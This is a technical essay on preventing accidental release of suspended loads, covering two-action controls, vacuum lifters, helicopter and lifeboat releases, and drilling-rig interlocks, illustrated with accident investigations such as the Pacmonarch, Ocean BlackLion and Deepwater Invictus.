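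Requiring the driller to hold both buttons can also help with a stored open command. If the driller presses them while the pipe's weight keeps the jaws wedged, then lets go, the output ends. The jaws will stay shut when the weight comes off, provided that the valve has returned to its closed position and released any pressure pushing them open. If the valve stayed where the last command put it, the jaws would still open and drop the pipe.

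The safety distance is much less useful here. ISO 13855:2024 excludes gravity falls, and the basic formula applies only if letting go of the buttons stops the danger. A nine-metre pipe that topples can land nine metres away, so the pipe's length matters more than the driller's hand speed. Fixed buttons beyond the pipe's reach, or behind a strong barrier, would protect the driller at the moment of release, but anyone else on the floor would need separate protection.

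Like a two-action control, a two-hand control does not help when the driller is wrong about whether the pipe is held. Suppose that in 10,000 lifts with a single button, five wrong commands come from accidental bumps and five from drillers who believe that the spider is holding the pipe when it isn't. A two-hand control might prevent all five commands caused by bumps. It would prevent none of the other five, because the driller's mistaken belief is a common cause of failure that leads both hands to press their buttons. Adding a third button for the driller's foot would not help either.

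A learned controller connected to both inputs would have the same weakness to a greater degree. It could send two signals within half a second every time, and both would come from the same calculation. The second signal can catch a mistaken release only if it depends on different information from the first.

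## Two-action release controls on cranes, helicopters and lifeboats

A two-action release control requires two separate movements, which one hand can make in turn. A helicopter pilot has to keep flying while dropping a load in an emergency, so a control that needed both hands would be of little use. Crane operators use two-action controls to release steel plates and sheets of glass. Lifeboat releases combine several movements with an interlock that senses whether the boat is afloat, but they must still work when people need to escape a sinking ship.

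### Vacuum lifters and lifting magnets

A vacuum lifter holds its load with suction pads, and a lifting magnet holds its load with a magnetic field. Neither has a hook or jaws under the load, so the load falls if the suction or magnetism is lost. EN 13155, a standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), covers these and other attachments that hang from a crane.

CEN's *Cranes* (2009), a superseded edition of the standard, accepts three forms of two-action control. The operator may use two separate hold-to-run controls, make two movements in sequence with one control, or unlock a lever that locks itself in neutral before moving it. The definition sets no minimum distance between the controls and no time limit, so two buttons close enough for one dropped spanner to press both could meet it.

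CEN's *Crane*, a 2014 draft revision, has the same rule for vacuum lifters and magnets: "The releasing of the load shall be actuated by a two action control." But a single action is enough in a "no-go area", which is closed to people during normal operation, or on a device that cannot release the load until the load is down.

CEN abandoned that draft in 2016, then published an edition in 2020 that changed the parts on vacuum lifters and magnets. An amendment followed in June 2025. Its main changes concern how manufacturers prove an attachment's strength, according to the foreword of the amended standard, CEN's *Crane*. If a manufacturer relies on testing alone, the attachment must hold twice its working limit without permanent deformation and three times the limit without dropping the load. The 2023 draft of the amendment, CEN's *Cranes*, does not change the two-action rule.

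The 2014 sentence is therefore good evidence of what the standard specifies, but a designer needs the current edition, including the February 2026 correction, for the exact wording. Hoist Magazine describes the same two-action rule for vacuum lifters, with both exceptions, and HSE's *Magnetic lifting devices* also specifies two control actions to release a load from a magnet.

The simplest vacuum lifter shows how a device can be unable to release until the load is down. A self-priming lifter has no pump. The crane pulls on a piston, which lowers the pressure behind the suction pad until the pull on the piston equals the weight of the load. The same pressure difference acts on the pad, so the gripping force is

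F = W × A<sub>pad</sub> / A<sub>piston</sub>

where W is the weight and the two As are the areas of the pad and the piston. With a pad twice the area of the piston, the grip is twice the weight, which is the minimum safety factor that Hoist Magazine gives. A heavier load produces a stronger grip. When the load lands, W falls towards zero and so does the grip, so the lifter releases without anyone pressing a button.

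In effect, this lifter checks whether its load has support, but not whether the support is adequate. A sheet resting on the edge of a lorry may take enough weight off the piston to weaken the grip, then slide off. Plate clamps, which grip steel plate between jaws, have a similar problem. CEN's 2014 draft required clamps for vertical plates to have a device to prevent accidental detachment when the plate is set down. It also required that a clamp not let go if it hits an obstacle or the crane's hook presses down on it.

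The exception for no-go areas depends on people staying out. Under the 2014 draft, a vacuum lifter in a closed area also did not have to hold its load for five minutes after a power failure. Someone who entered through an open gate could therefore be standing under a load that a single bump or power cut could drop.

### When the crane loses power

A two-action control does not prevent a load from falling if the power fails. According to the 2014 draft and HSE's guidance, what happens to the load then depends on how the attachment grips it.

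| Attachment | Effect of losing power | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Pumped vacuum lifter | The pump stops and leaks gradually weaken the grip | Vacuum reserve with a one-way valve |
| Venturi vacuum lifter, which uses compressed air to create suction | Suction stops when the air supply fails | Reserve of compressed air or vacuum, with a one-way valve |
| Turbine vacuum lifter, which uses a fan | Suction fades as the fan slows | Battery or flywheel |
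| Self-priming vacuum lifter | None, since it uses no power | Spare piston travel to make up for leaks |
| Electromagnet on an external supply | It can drop the load | Standby battery |
| Permanent or electro-permanent magnet | It keeps holding | None needed for power failure |

CEN's draft exempted some turbine lifters from the five-minute requirement. Unless the load weighed under 20 kilograms, the operator had to steer it by handles from outside the danger zone. A warning also had to sound or light up as soon as the power failed, and the operator could not lift the pads above 1.8 metres.

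HSE's *Vacuum lifting equipment* likewise recommends a reserve that holds for at least five minutes wherever possible, with a warning when the reserve falls below 80% of its normal vacuum. Because five minutes may be too short for a high lift with a serious leak, HSE calls for safety arms under the load, or something equally effective, for lifts above 10 metres. For magnets that run on an external supply and can lift more than 20 kilograms, it recommends a battery that can hold the full working load for at least ten minutes. Where people are close by, it recommends duplicate cables, connections and power controllers, or a second device that holds the load mechanically.

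HSE also suggests that employers consider permanent magnets that use electricity only to release the load. Where they suit the work, these are better than relying on a battery, because the magnet keeps holding the plate if a battery dies or a cable is cut. A pipe elevator that needs power only to open works on the same principle.

Some magnets also let the operator turn the power down to shed extra plates picked up from a stack, then turn it back up to secure the plate that remains. If that control takes only one action, an accidental touch at height could drop the load even if the release button is guarded. A designer should either guard this control too or allow the power to be reduced only near the stack.

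### Releasing people carried under a helicopter

Helicopters sometimes carry people outside the cabin, for example on a rescue hoist. The load may have to be released in flight, so the release control cannot require the load to have landed first. The operator's actions are the main protection against releasing it by mistake.

American and European rules on releasing a helicopter's external load are almost identical. In the United States, 14 CFR 27.865 covers smaller helicopters and 14 CFR 29.865 covers larger ones. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same numbers with the prefix CS. eCFR's *§ 29.865 External loads* and EASA's *CS 27.865 External loads* (2018) both require a quick-release system for any load that the pilot can jettison, with a primary release and a backup isolated from each other. The primary control must be on one of the pilot's main flight controls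 or somewhere equally accessible, and using it must not dangerously limit the pilot's control of the aircraft.

These rules do not require a second action to release ordinary cargo. If the load includes a person, the primary release must have a dual actuation device, and the backup must have a separate one. Without the second device, an accidental knock on the backup control could drop the person, even if the primary control were well guarded.

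EASA defines a dual actuation device as a control that needs two distinct actions in sequence. In its example, the operator must remove a lock pin before they can operate the switch or lever that releases the load.

A simple switch under a hinged cover does not qualify as a two-action control, because pilots become so familiar with covered switches that they can lift the cover and operate the switch in one motion. EASA reports that this has led to accidental releases. EASA's *CS-29 Amendment 6* applies the same definition and the same objection to large helicopters.

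EASA does not say how many such releases there were, so its account does not show how much safer a lock pin is. The mechanism is still plausible. A second action helps partly because the pilot pauses before it and might notice that their thumb is on the wrong switch, but practice removes that pause. Pulling a pin and then moving a lever is harder to merge into one motion, though a pilot who did it every day would no doubt get faster at that too.

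The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted the American requirements in its *Rotorcraft Load Combination Safety Requirements* (1999), after several preventable releases of people carried outside helicopters. It found 22 accidents between mid-1983 and 1998 that the new rules could have prevented or made less severe. Nine people died in them and two were seriously injured. These figures are only a rough guide to the value of two-action releases, because some of the accidents were not accidental releases and the rules also covered other matters, such as the strength of attachments and communication with the person outside.

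The FAA estimated that the whole package could prevent at least half of such accidents. It put the average cost at about $9,000 per helicopter over its life and the safety benefit at about $51,000, before discounting. These figures support the package but do not isolate the effect of a dual actuation device.

Electrical faults can also release a load, whatever the pilot does with the pin. The rules therefore require protection against lightning, faults in other aircraft systems and electromagnetic interference. A release system must withstand a radio field of at least 20 volts per metre if it carries ordinary cargo, and at least 200 volts per metre if it carries people.

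### Five seconds and one in a billion

The same release has to work quickly when the pilot needs it, for example if an engine fails while someone is on the hoist or if the cable catches on something. Dropping the person is likely to kill them, but keeping hold could kill everyone on board as well.

Under EASA's guidance, the primary system should release the load in less than five seconds in all cases. Many primary systems do so within milliseconds once the operator triggers them. The backup may be slower. For example, a set of manual cable cutters could take up to 30 seconds.

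EASA counts the 30 seconds from the operator's release command. If a designer times the primary system the same way, the five seconds exclude the time the pilot takes to decide to release the load, find the pin and pull it. On a system that releases in milliseconds, those steps account for nearly all of the delay. A release could meet the limit and still be too slow in practice, so trials should time it from the start of the emergency.

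The guidance also sets a reliability target for the whole external load system, including the hoist, the hook, their supporting structure and the release controls. Failures that could cause a catastrophe, a serious injury or a death should occur no more than once in 10<sup>9</sup> flights. Lesser but still significant failures have a limit of one in 100,000 flights. At the stricter rate, a fleet making a million flights a year with external loads would average one such failure every thousand years.

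No manufacturer could demonstrate that rate by testing. EASA asks for each functional device to be tested at least 30 times on systems that carry people, and ten times on systems for other cargo. Even if all 30 tests succeed, the true failure rate could be nearly one in ten, at the usual 95% confidence level. Manufacturers therefore rely on analysis to support the figure of one in a billion. Engineers list the ways the system could fail, work out which combinations of faults would cause each failure, and estimate their probabilities. They also examine parts that have no duplicate, such as the cable and the hook.

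The target covers equipment failures but not pilots' mistakes, so a system could meet it even if pilots dropped loads by mistake far more often than once in a billion flights.

### Hooks that open under load

A lifeboat on the side of a ship usually hangs from two wire ropes, called falls, with a hook at each end of the boat. An off-load hook opens only when the boat is floating and the falls are slack. An on-load hook can also open while carrying the boat's weight, so the crew can get away if the lowering gear jams and leaves the boat hanging. Both hooks have to open together, because a boat hanging from one end tips its crew out.

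The bulk carrier *Pacmonarch* had hooks of this kind, which the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine Investigation Report M00W0265* describes. In normal use, the crew lowered the boat into the water, took out a safety pin and pulled one handle, which opened both hooks through cables. A water-pressure switch on the keel controlled an interlock. While the boat was out of the water, a small lever blocked the cable mechanism so that the handle could not move. Once the boat was afloat, the switch energised a solenoid (an electrical actuator), which pulled the lever clear.

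To override the interlock in an emergency, the crew had to break a clear plastic window, lift the blocking lever by hand and then pull the release handle. This is a stronger barrier than a covered switch because breaking the window leaves visible damage and nobody does it in ordinary use.

The water-pressure switch detects only water at the keel, not whether the hooks have closed properly or the crew are ready to leave. It also leaves the release unblocked the whole time the boat is afloat, including when the crew are reconnecting the hooks to come back aboard.

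### The fall from the *Pacmonarch*

On 26 October 2000, while the ship was at anchor off Vancouver, its crew began launching a lifeboat for a trip ashore, with four men inside. When the boat was about 15 metres above the sea, the after hook separated from its ring, and the boat swung down and hung almost vertically from the forward hook. That hook then opened, and the boat, which was designed to withstand a fall of three metres, fell stern first into the water. Three of the men died.

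Nobody had operated the release. The Board concluded that a securing wire had probably caught on a fitting near the stern as the boat swung out. The stern stayed up while the bow kept descending, until the boat was tilted at about 40 degrees. When the wire came free, the suspension ring at the stern most likely pushed past a small latch and came out of the hook, which was still closed. The latch was meant to keep a slack ring in place and could not take a significant load.

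The forward hook should still have held. Its tail pressed on a blocking part, which a reset lever kept in place. The interlock was supposed to stop the lever from moving, but it no longer blocked the lever's cable. When the boat swung down, the jolt moved the lever to the open position, as pulling the handle would have done.

The interlock had probably disengaged during an earlier recovery from the sea. With the boat afloat, the solenoid kept the blocking lever out of the way, and the waves loaded and unloaded the hooks. The reset lever could then slip down slightly and move its end of the cable past the point where the interlock could catch it. When the boat left the water, the blocking lever returned to its normal position without blocking anything. The fault went unnoticed because the hook could still carry the boat in a steady lift.

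The crew had little chance of noticing that the hooks were not properly reset. The green lamp meant to show a proper reset stayed lit even after a reset lever had dropped by as much as 30 millimetres, and each lamp on the panel could indicate two opposite conditions. The painted marks on the reset levers did not line up even when the hooks were correctly closed. Steel plates hid the point where the interlock met the cable mechanism, and checking the after hook meant leaning halfway out of a hatch in a bulky lifejacket. Most of the crew knew little English, the language of the instructions.

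The investigators found no fault in the water-pressure switch. The weak point was the assumption that a lever in its normal position must be blocking the hooks. A safety controller that used the same small switches as the lamps would have led to the same error as the crew's.

The boat met all the requirements of SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea. Less than three months earlier, an empty lifeboat on a sister ship, the *Washington Trader*, had fallen in almost the same way during a drill in Australia.

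### Rules for more stable hooks

The *Pacmonarch* investigators tested the hooks in a machine and found that weight on a fully reset hook pushed its reset lever towards the open position. The force on the forward hook's lever rose from 3 kilograms with no load to about 30 kilograms with a 1,700-kilogram load. Friction, which also increased with the load, normally kept the lever in place. The Board attributed the opening force to a manufacturing error in the cam's shape.

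In 2006, Research Project 555 by Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency found that many on-load lifeboat hooks that complied with the rules were unstable by design, meaning that the boat's weight tended to turn them open and only the operating mechanism held them shut. A worn part, a badly adjusted cable or an incomplete reset could then drop the boat. The remedy was a stable hook, which the boat's weight does not tend to open.

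Early responses to the *Pacmonarch* accident dealt mainly with that type of boat. Class NK, the Japanese classification society, reported that ships under its supervision had received about 340 boats from the same manufacturer since 1987. After talks with Class NK, the manufacturer was to stop making the release mechanism, supply existing boats with safety bars to block accidental opening, and simplify its manual. The Bahamas, where the ship was registered, recommended a viewing port so that crews could see the interlock itself. The ship's managers replaced the lifeboats on the *Pacmonarch* and another sister ship with a different make.

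International rules for lifeboat hooks took longer. In 2009 the International Maritime Organization (IMO) issued guidance on fall preventer devices, which are strops or pins that hold the boat if a hook opens by accident. In 2011 it adopted stricter requirements for the hooks themselves. The boat's weight must not put force on the operating mechanism of a fully closed hook, and the load must not turn the locking parts open. A water-pressure interlock must reset automatically when the boat leaves the water. Releasing the boat under load must require several deliberate, sustained actions, and the override must have extra mechanical protection.

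The IMO also applied the main requirements for hook stability to existing ships. Their owners had to replace or modify unsuitable hooks by the first scheduled dry-docking after 1 July 2014, and no later than 1 July 2019. This was a better remedy than more training alone, because a stable hook stays shut even when a tired crew has missed a warning sign. A fall preventer protects the crew on the way down but is more awkward, because they have to remove it before the boat can leave and someone might forget in an evacuation.

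### Accidental release and failure to release

Each extra action, pin or interlock makes an accidental release less likely but adds another way for a needed release to fail. A pin can jam, and a water-pressure switch can fail to detect the sea. Requiring a second person's consent has the same two effects.

Helicopter designers provide a primary and a backup release, and require two actions to operate each. Requiring two actions makes it harder to drop someone by accident. The backup lets the pilot release the load if the primary fails, but it also adds another way to drop someone by accident, so it needs its own dual actuation device. Like the backup release, a lifeboat's override lets the crew escape when the interlock would otherwise keep them attached.

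How difficult a release should be to operate also depends on how often people use the equipment. The *Pacmonarch*'s crew had launched each lifeboat three or four times since the ship's delivery in July, and had never needed one to abandon ship. Every launch risked an accidental release, while opening a hook under load would help only in a rare emergency. That is a good reason to make on-load release difficult, as long as frightened people can still manage it in the dark.

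A pipe elevator can usually keep holding its load safely, so a rig can use a slower and stricter release than a helicopter can. But habit is a greater problem on a rig. A crew handling 20 lengths of pipe an hour would open the elevator 240 times in a 12-hour shift. Any two movements repeated that often are likely to merge into one, which would leave the driller very little time to reconsider.

If a particular rig must be able to drop the pipe in an emergency, the designer should provide a separate override behind a seal or window that the crew has to break. Making the everyday control quick enough for that emergency would weaken the protection on every routine lift.

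## Interlocks that keep pipe held on a drilling rig

On a drilling rig, an interlock between the elevator and the spider has to catch the mistaken commands that two-action controls let through. The basic version needs no electronics and suits lowering a single column of pipe into a well. It works much less well when two separate pipes are on the rig floor.

### Lowering one length of pipe

Casing is the steel pipe that lines a well. Crews lower it as a string, a column of lengths called joints that are screwed together end to end. In the 1987 US patent *Well casing grip assurance system*, Mosing and Webre describe how crews use the elevator and the spider together to hold and lower the string.

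At the start of a cycle, the string hangs from the elevator and passes through the open spider. The driller lowers it until the elevator is just above the spider, and the spider's slips close around the pipe. The string now hangs from the spider, which completes the first hand-over. The elevator opens and moves up, and the crew screws another joint into the top of the string.

The elevator then comes down over the new joint and closes below its collar, the wide threaded sleeve at the top. It lifts the string slightly, which frees the spider's slips to open. In this second hand-over, the load passes from the spider back to the elevator. The driller lowers the string by the length of the new joint, and the cycle begins again.

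A string of 300 joints takes about 600 hand-overs. In each one, the elevator and the spider both grip the same pipe for a moment before one lets go. The safety rule is that each tool may open only while the other is gripping the pipe.

### Enforcing the rule with four valves

In Mosing and Webre's design, compressed air opens and closes both tools. Each tool has a control valve that the operator works with a handle, and a position valve linked mechanically to the slips.

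Air for the elevator must pass through the spider's position valve before it reaches the elevator's control valve. The linkage holds the position valve open only when the spider's slips have seated fully around the pipe. Otherwise the valve blocks the air, and the operator can still move the elevator's handle to "open", but there is no pressure to lift the elevator's slips. Air for the spider passes through the elevator's position valve in the same way.

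The position valves also respond to one kind of bad grip. If the slips close on a collar, which is wider than the pipe, they cannot sink far enough into their housing to wedge properly, and the string may slide through. When the slips do not sink far enough, the linkage leaves the position valve closed, so the other tool cannot open.

If the air hose between the tools bursts, the elevator loses the air it needs to open, and the string's weight keeps the elevator's slips wedged shut. A position valve that jams open is more dangerous, because the other tool can then open at any time. Each tool has only one position valve, so a single jam is enough to defeat the interlock, and the crew might not discover it until someone opens the wrong tool.

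The same air also closes the slips. At the start of a run both tools are open, so neither has the air it needs to close. A later patent by Castille, Webre and Mosing, *Apparatus and method for improved tubular grip assurance*, includes manual bypass valves that supply air to one tool whether the other is open or closed.

Their patent also addresses delay. Slips take time to move, and the interlock may not work properly until it has detected their new position and responded. The hoses between the elevator and the spider were typically about 120 feet (37 metres) long and three-quarters of an inch wide, which slowed the response. Castille and colleagues send only a signal over that distance, through a quarter-inch hose that holds a ninth as much air. The signal opens a valve that sits about three feet from the tool's control valve and supplies the working air.

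Commercial interlocks follow the same rule. In Weatherford's *Integrated Safety Interlock System* (2015), two valves on a control panel sense whether the spider and elevator are open or closed and prevent the operator from opening both at once. One person can run the system from the driller's cabin. Weatherford presents the smaller crew as a safety benefit, presumably because fewer people have to work near the pipe, but a smaller crew also leaves fewer people to notice a mistake.

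### Open commands that wait for the weight to come off

On the rigs that Mosing and Webre describe, a worker called the stabber stood in the derrick, the tower above the rig floor, and operated the elevator's control valve. The stabber sometimes moved the handle to "open" while the string was still hanging from the elevator. The slips did not open, because the string's weight held them down and air pressure alone could not lift them, but the open command remained stored.

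The string could fall if it hit an obstruction in the well. The elevator kept moving down until the driller reacted, so the weight came off and the slips opened. Because the spider was also open, the string fell down the well if it then worked free of the obstruction. An early "open" command also led to a dropped joint of casing on the drillship *Deepwater Invictus* in December 2020, according to the US Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's *Accident Investigation Report* (2021).

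Mosing and Webre's four valves remove most of this danger without cancelling the command. While the spider is open, the elevator has no air, so no pressure lifts its slips when the string lands on an obstruction. But moving the handle to "open" also vents the air that was pushing the slips closed. Until the load returns, neither air pressure nor the string's weight holds them down.

The handle also stays at "open", so when the spider closes, air reaches the elevator, which opens without a new command as soon as the spider takes the weight. This is safe as long as both tools are gripping the same string.

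Hydraulic spiders can respond immediately to a mistaken command. They work at 2,000 to 3,000 pounds per square inch, compared with 80 to 150 for air-powered tools, and Castille and colleagues warn that this pressure can force the slips open under load. Their spider console therefore has two valves that the operator must both shift to open the slips, though this does not replace the interlock.

### Checking for a load instead of a grip

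The interlocks described so far keep a tool shut unless the other tool is gripping. *Elevator grip assurance* (Bouligny, Theriot and Comeaux, 2014) is a patent for a lock that instead checks whether anything is hanging from the elevator. According to the patent, no earlier interlock had kept a tool from opening by sensing a load.

One version of the lock hangs between the hoist and the elevator. An air cylinder holds its two hinged parts at an angle to each other. When the elevator picks up a joint, the weight overcomes the cylinder and pulls the two parts into line. This movement operates a valve that blocks the elevator's power supply, so the elevator cannot open. When the weight comes off, the cylinder pushes the parts back and the supply returns. People on the rig floor can also tell from the angle whether the elevator is carrying a load.

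The crew has to set the lock to allow for the weight of the elevator and any other equipment below it. If this equipment weighs 3,000 pounds and a joint weighs 2,000, the lock must respond at a load between 3,000 and 5,000 pounds. A lock set to 5,500 pounds for a job with heavier equipment would not detect the joint.

Even a correctly set lock cannot detect why the weight has come off. A joint standing on the rig floor puts little or no weight on the elevator, but will topple if the elevator opens. Also, if the operator moves the control to "open" while the lock is blocking the power, and leaves it there, the command may remain stored and may open the elevator as soon as the joint touches down.

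A rig could combine the two checks, so that the elevator opens only when it is carrying no load and the spider is gripping. That would prevent more accidents than either check alone, but the spider might be gripping a different pipe from the one in the elevator.

### Two tools holding two pipes

Crews often save time by screwing two or more joints together in advance to form a stand, which they store upright in the derrick. They can build stands over a mouse hole, a separate hole in the rig floor, while drilling continues at the main well.

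Neuville and colleagues explain why the basic interlock fails during this work. The spider holds the first joint in the mouse hole while the elevator brings the second one over. Both tools signal that they are closed, so the interlock allows either one to open. But until the crew has screwed the joints together, each tool is the only thing holding its joint. Opening the elevator would drop the second joint onto the rig floor, and opening the spider would drop the first joint down the hole.

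The safety rule is about two tools gripping the same pipe, but the interlock checks only that both are closed. This difference does not matter when a crew lowers casing one joint at a time, because the main elevator and the spider hold the same string at every hand-over. Even then, the smaller elevator that brings in each new joint is generally not part of the interlock.

Stored open commands also become more dangerous. Suppose an air-powered elevator is carrying the second joint with its handle already at "open". The spider is gripping the first joint, so the elevator has air, and only the weight of the second joint keeps the elevator's slips shut. When the crew rests the second joint on the first, the weight comes off the slips, the elevator opens, and the joint topples before anyone has screwed it in.

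Another difficulty arises when the elevator lifts a finished stand out of the spider and transfers it to the racking system, the machinery that stores stands in the derrick, because this leaves the spider empty. If the interlock checks only whether the spider is closed, the crew can close the empty spider and then open the elevator. If the interlock requires the spider to be gripping a pipe, the crew has to bypass the interlock to open the elevator.

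Lowering 300 joints one at a time may require bypassing the interlock only once, at the beginning. Building the same joints into stands of three could require 100 bypasses, and the operator has to remember to switch the interlock back on after each one.

### A fixed order of steps

The cam-operated drum that Neuville and colleagues patented tracks the progress of the job as well as the state of the tools. For a stand of three joints, the drum has ten positions, and at each one the control system unlocks only the control the operator needs next.

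| Step | Situation | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The elevator is around the first joint | Close the elevator |
| 2 | The first joint is in the open spider | Close the spider |
| 3 | The spider is holding the first joint | Open the elevator |
| 4 | The elevator is around the second joint | Close the elevator |
| 5 | The second joint is standing on the first | Open the spider, after the crew confirms that the joints are screwed together |
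| 6 | The elevator is just above the spider again, holding both joints | Close the spider |
| 7 | The spider is holding both joints | Open the elevator |
| 8 | The elevator is around the third joint | Close the elevator |
| 9 | The third joint is standing on the second | Open the spider, after the crew confirms that the joints are screwed together |
| 10 | The racking system is holding the finished stand | Open the elevator |

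The drum matters most between steps 4 and 5, when each tool is holding a separate pipe and the basic interlock would let either one open. With the drum, the elevator's control locks as soon as the elevator has gripped the second joint, and the spider's control stays locked until a worker confirms, for example with a foot pedal, that the joints are screwed together. Labels on the drum show the current step, so an operator who has lost track can check.

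The fixed order makes the system less flexible, so it needs some ways around the sequence. Crews can swap the drum within minutes for one that suits a stand of a different size, or run it backwards to take stands apart. An override also lets the operator reopen the elevator if it has closed badly on a joint. It locks the other functions until the operator turns it back and closes the elevator again. But if an operator used it while a joint was in the air, the joint could fall.

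Expro's commercial *Rack Back Console* has the same main features, including the drum and the confirmation that the joints are properly connected. Expro presents it as a way to reduce dropped joints and stands, but gives no accident figures. The case for the sequencer rests on its logic, which addresses the known weakness of the basic interlock.

Step 10 is the least protected. The system automatically suspends the interlock so the elevator can open while the spider is empty. The interlock comes back on when the elevator closes at the start of the next stand, so the operator does not have to remember to restore it. But in the patent's description, the drum moves to step 10 when the operator presses a button, without a signal from the racking system. If the operator presses the button too early and then opens the elevator, nothing is holding the stand.

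### An early release on Thunder Horse

BSEE's *Accident Investigation Report* (2023) describes a similar mistake by a driller on the *Thunder Horse* platform in the Gulf of Mexico on 18 February 2023. The crew was pulling drill pipe out of a well and taking it apart in stands, and the driller made the mistake with the 13th stand.

The driller rested the string's weight on the slips and lowered the elevator just clear of the shoulder at the top of the stand. A floor worker unscrewed the stand from the string with a powered wrench. The racking system should have gripped the stand next, but the driller opened the elevator first. The stand fell across the rig floor, where several people were working. One of them slipped while running away and injured a knee. BSEE concluded that the accident could have killed several people.

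A grip-sensing interlock would probably have allowed this release, because the slips were gripping the string. A load-sensing lock would probably have allowed it too, because the elevator was no longer carrying the stand. When the worker unscrewed the connection, the stand separated from the string, although neither the slips nor the elevator had moved. To prevent the accident, an interlock would have needed a signal that the racking system was holding the stand.

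BSEE's report mentions no interlock. BSEE blames the driller for not following written instructions to confirm that the racking system had the pipe, and for poor communication with the assistant driller. The same driller had opened an elevator too early on 3 January, less than seven weeks before, which is a good reason not to rely on instructions alone.

### The Ocean BlackLion accident

On 26 January 2022, a driller on the drillship *Ocean BlackLion* in the Gulf of Mexico dropped a joint of drill pipe. The ship's elevator had two interlocks, but neither was active at the time (BSEE, *Accident Investigation Report*, 2022).

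The crew had started work at midnight, after reviewing the procedure and a safety analysis for the job. They built one stand and stored it without any trouble. The next joint was about 42 feet (13 metres) long and weighed about 2,000 pounds (900 kilograms). It lay on the pipe skate, a machine that carries pipe to the rig floor.

The driller closed the elevator on the joint and hoisted the joint to 33 feet (10 metres), then paused so that the skate's operator could bring out an arm to steady it. The driller next had to open the slips in the floor, which the crew kept closed to cover the hole. The right joystick controlled the slips and the left one controlled the elevator. While preparing to open the slips, the driller double-clicked the left joystick by mistake.

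The elevator opened, and the joint fell about 33 feet back onto the skate. It came to rest diagonally, about 4 feet (1.2 metres) from the skate's operator, and nobody was hurt.

The joysticks were identical and needed the same double-click, so the second click gave no warning of the mistake.

One of the two interlocks was in the rig's software. It worked only after the driller selected a mode called "Well Center Standbuilding", and the driller had not selected it. BSEE found that the software had not been sufficiently commissioned (checked and adjusted at installation) and that the crew lacked thorough training in it.

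The other interlock was a mechanical pin inside the elevator, which would have kept the elevator shut whichever joystick the driller used. The pin engages only when the pipe is almost vertical, and the elevator was still tilted towards the skate. Hoisting the joint another two to five feet, to the 35 to 38 feet needed for the pin to engage, might have prevented the accident.

For the first part of every lift, then, the software interlock was the only one of the two that could protect the crew, and it depended on the driller remembering to select a mode. It would be safer to have the interlock on by default, or to prevent the hoist from lifting a joint until it is on. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Recommended practice for establishing and working in the red zone* (2019) says that interlock systems on the rig floor must be automated, and that no single error or failure should be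 able to cause a serious accident. This guidance is for Norwegian rigs and did not apply to the *BlackLion*, but the ship lacked these safeguards. Once the lift had begun without the software interlock, one wrong double-click was enough to drop the joint.

The other kinds of interlock would have given different results:

- An interlock that checked only whether the slips were closed would have let the elevator open, because the slips were closed over an empty hole.
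- An interlock that required the slips to be gripping a pipe would have kept the elevator shut.
- A load-sensing lock could have worked if the crew had set it low enough. A 42-foot joint with its top 33 feet up may still have had its lower end on the skate, which would have left only about half its weight on the elevator.
- A step-by-step sequencer would have locked the elevator's control throughout the lift.

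BSEE does not explain which conditions the *BlackLion*'s software checked, so selecting the right mode would probably, but not certainly, have prevented the accident.

Afterwards, a technician from the manufacturer adjusted the system on board and gave the crews more training. The rig's owner, Diamond Offshore, also planned to study whether to redesign the joysticks. Giving them different shapes would help, because a driller could then tell them apart by touch while watching the pipe.

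### When the "locked" signal is wrong

An interlock can also be active and give a wrong indication. On 17 October 2020, the *West Bollsta* rig was preparing to drill in the Norwegian part of the Barents Sea when it dropped a joint of riser pipe 22.9 metres long and weighing 26.5 tonnes. The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Investigation of dropped riser joint on West Bollsta on 17 October 2020* (2021) reports that both the control system and a worker had indicated that it was safe to lift.

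The rig used a lifting tool that fitted inside the end of the joint. A piston moved down and expanded a ring into a groove in the joint's inner wall. Four rods moved down with the piston, and a second ring was then meant to turn over the tops of the rods to hold them down. A switch detected the second ring's movement and sent the "locked" signal to the driller's screen.

The screen showed the tool as locked. The driller also asked a worker on the floor to check, and the worker saw the second ring turn and confirmed that the tool was locked. When the joint was almost vertical, it came off the tool and fell. Nobody was hurt, but PSA found that a small change in direction could have sent it into the driller's cabin, where six people were.

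PSA did not establish a single cause. Seadrill, the company running the rig, concluded that the tool had most probably never locked, because it had slipped slightly out of position before the driller activated it. Tests on land supported this explanation. The tool could not lock when it was pulled out by 20 millimetres on one side. The rods stayed up and stopped the second ring from turning fully, but the ring could still move a few millimetres, which might have been enough to trigger the "locked" signal.

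The system had only one such switch and no way to detect a fault in it. The crew already knew that the switch sometimes showed "locked" when the tool was unlocked, and vice versa. The icons for locking and unlocking on the driller's screen were identical except for their text, much like the *BlackLion*'s joysticks.

The worker's check added little protection because it relied on the movement of the same ring as the switch. A small turn of the ring could make both give a false reading, which is a common-cause failure. The rods were a better guide, but a worker had to stand very close and look through small holes to see them. The manual did not explain how to make this check, and it described an older version of the tool with a hand-operated second lock.

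Before lifting, the driller needed to know whether the first ring had expanded into the groove. A sensor on the rods would have detected this more reliably than one on the second ring, because the rods could go down only if the first ring had expanded.

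## Requiring two people to release a load

Shortly after 3 a.m. on 20 December 2020, the crew of the drillship *Deepwater Invictus* was trying to hang a joint of casing in a spider on the rig floor. The joint was 42 feet (13 metres) long and weighed 4,725 pounds (about 2.1 tonnes). The driller raised and lowered the hoist, and a panel operator opened and closed the elevator that gripped the joint.

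The spider's slips would not grip. After several attempts, according to BSEE, the crew agreed that the driller would lift the joint out of the spider and stand it on the rig floor so the casing crew could find out what was wrong with the slips. During this troubleshooting, the panel operator commanded the elevator to open, but the joint's weight kept it shut. When the driller set the joint down, the load on the hoist dropped from 6,000 pounds to zero and the elevator opened.

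The joint fell across the rig floor and hit pipe stored in the derrick. A member of the casing crew had walked into the restricted area without the driller's knowledge just as the joint touched down, but he saw it falling and escaped unhurt.

In this case, the elevator acted on a stored open command, and the release took the actions of two people. The operator's command had no effect while the joint was hanging, and the driller could have stood the joint on the floor safely if the elevator had kept its grip.

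BSEE gives the early command as the probable cause and lists no contributing causes, which seems too narrow. The ship's crew had never used this kind of panel to pick up casing, and the operator was working it alone for the first time after supervised training. BSEE does not explain why he gave the command. BSEE calls the panel a rack back console, and Expro's product of that name controls both the elevator and the spider. If this panel was similar, the operator may have meant to open the spider's slips for inspection.

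### A pedal for the driller

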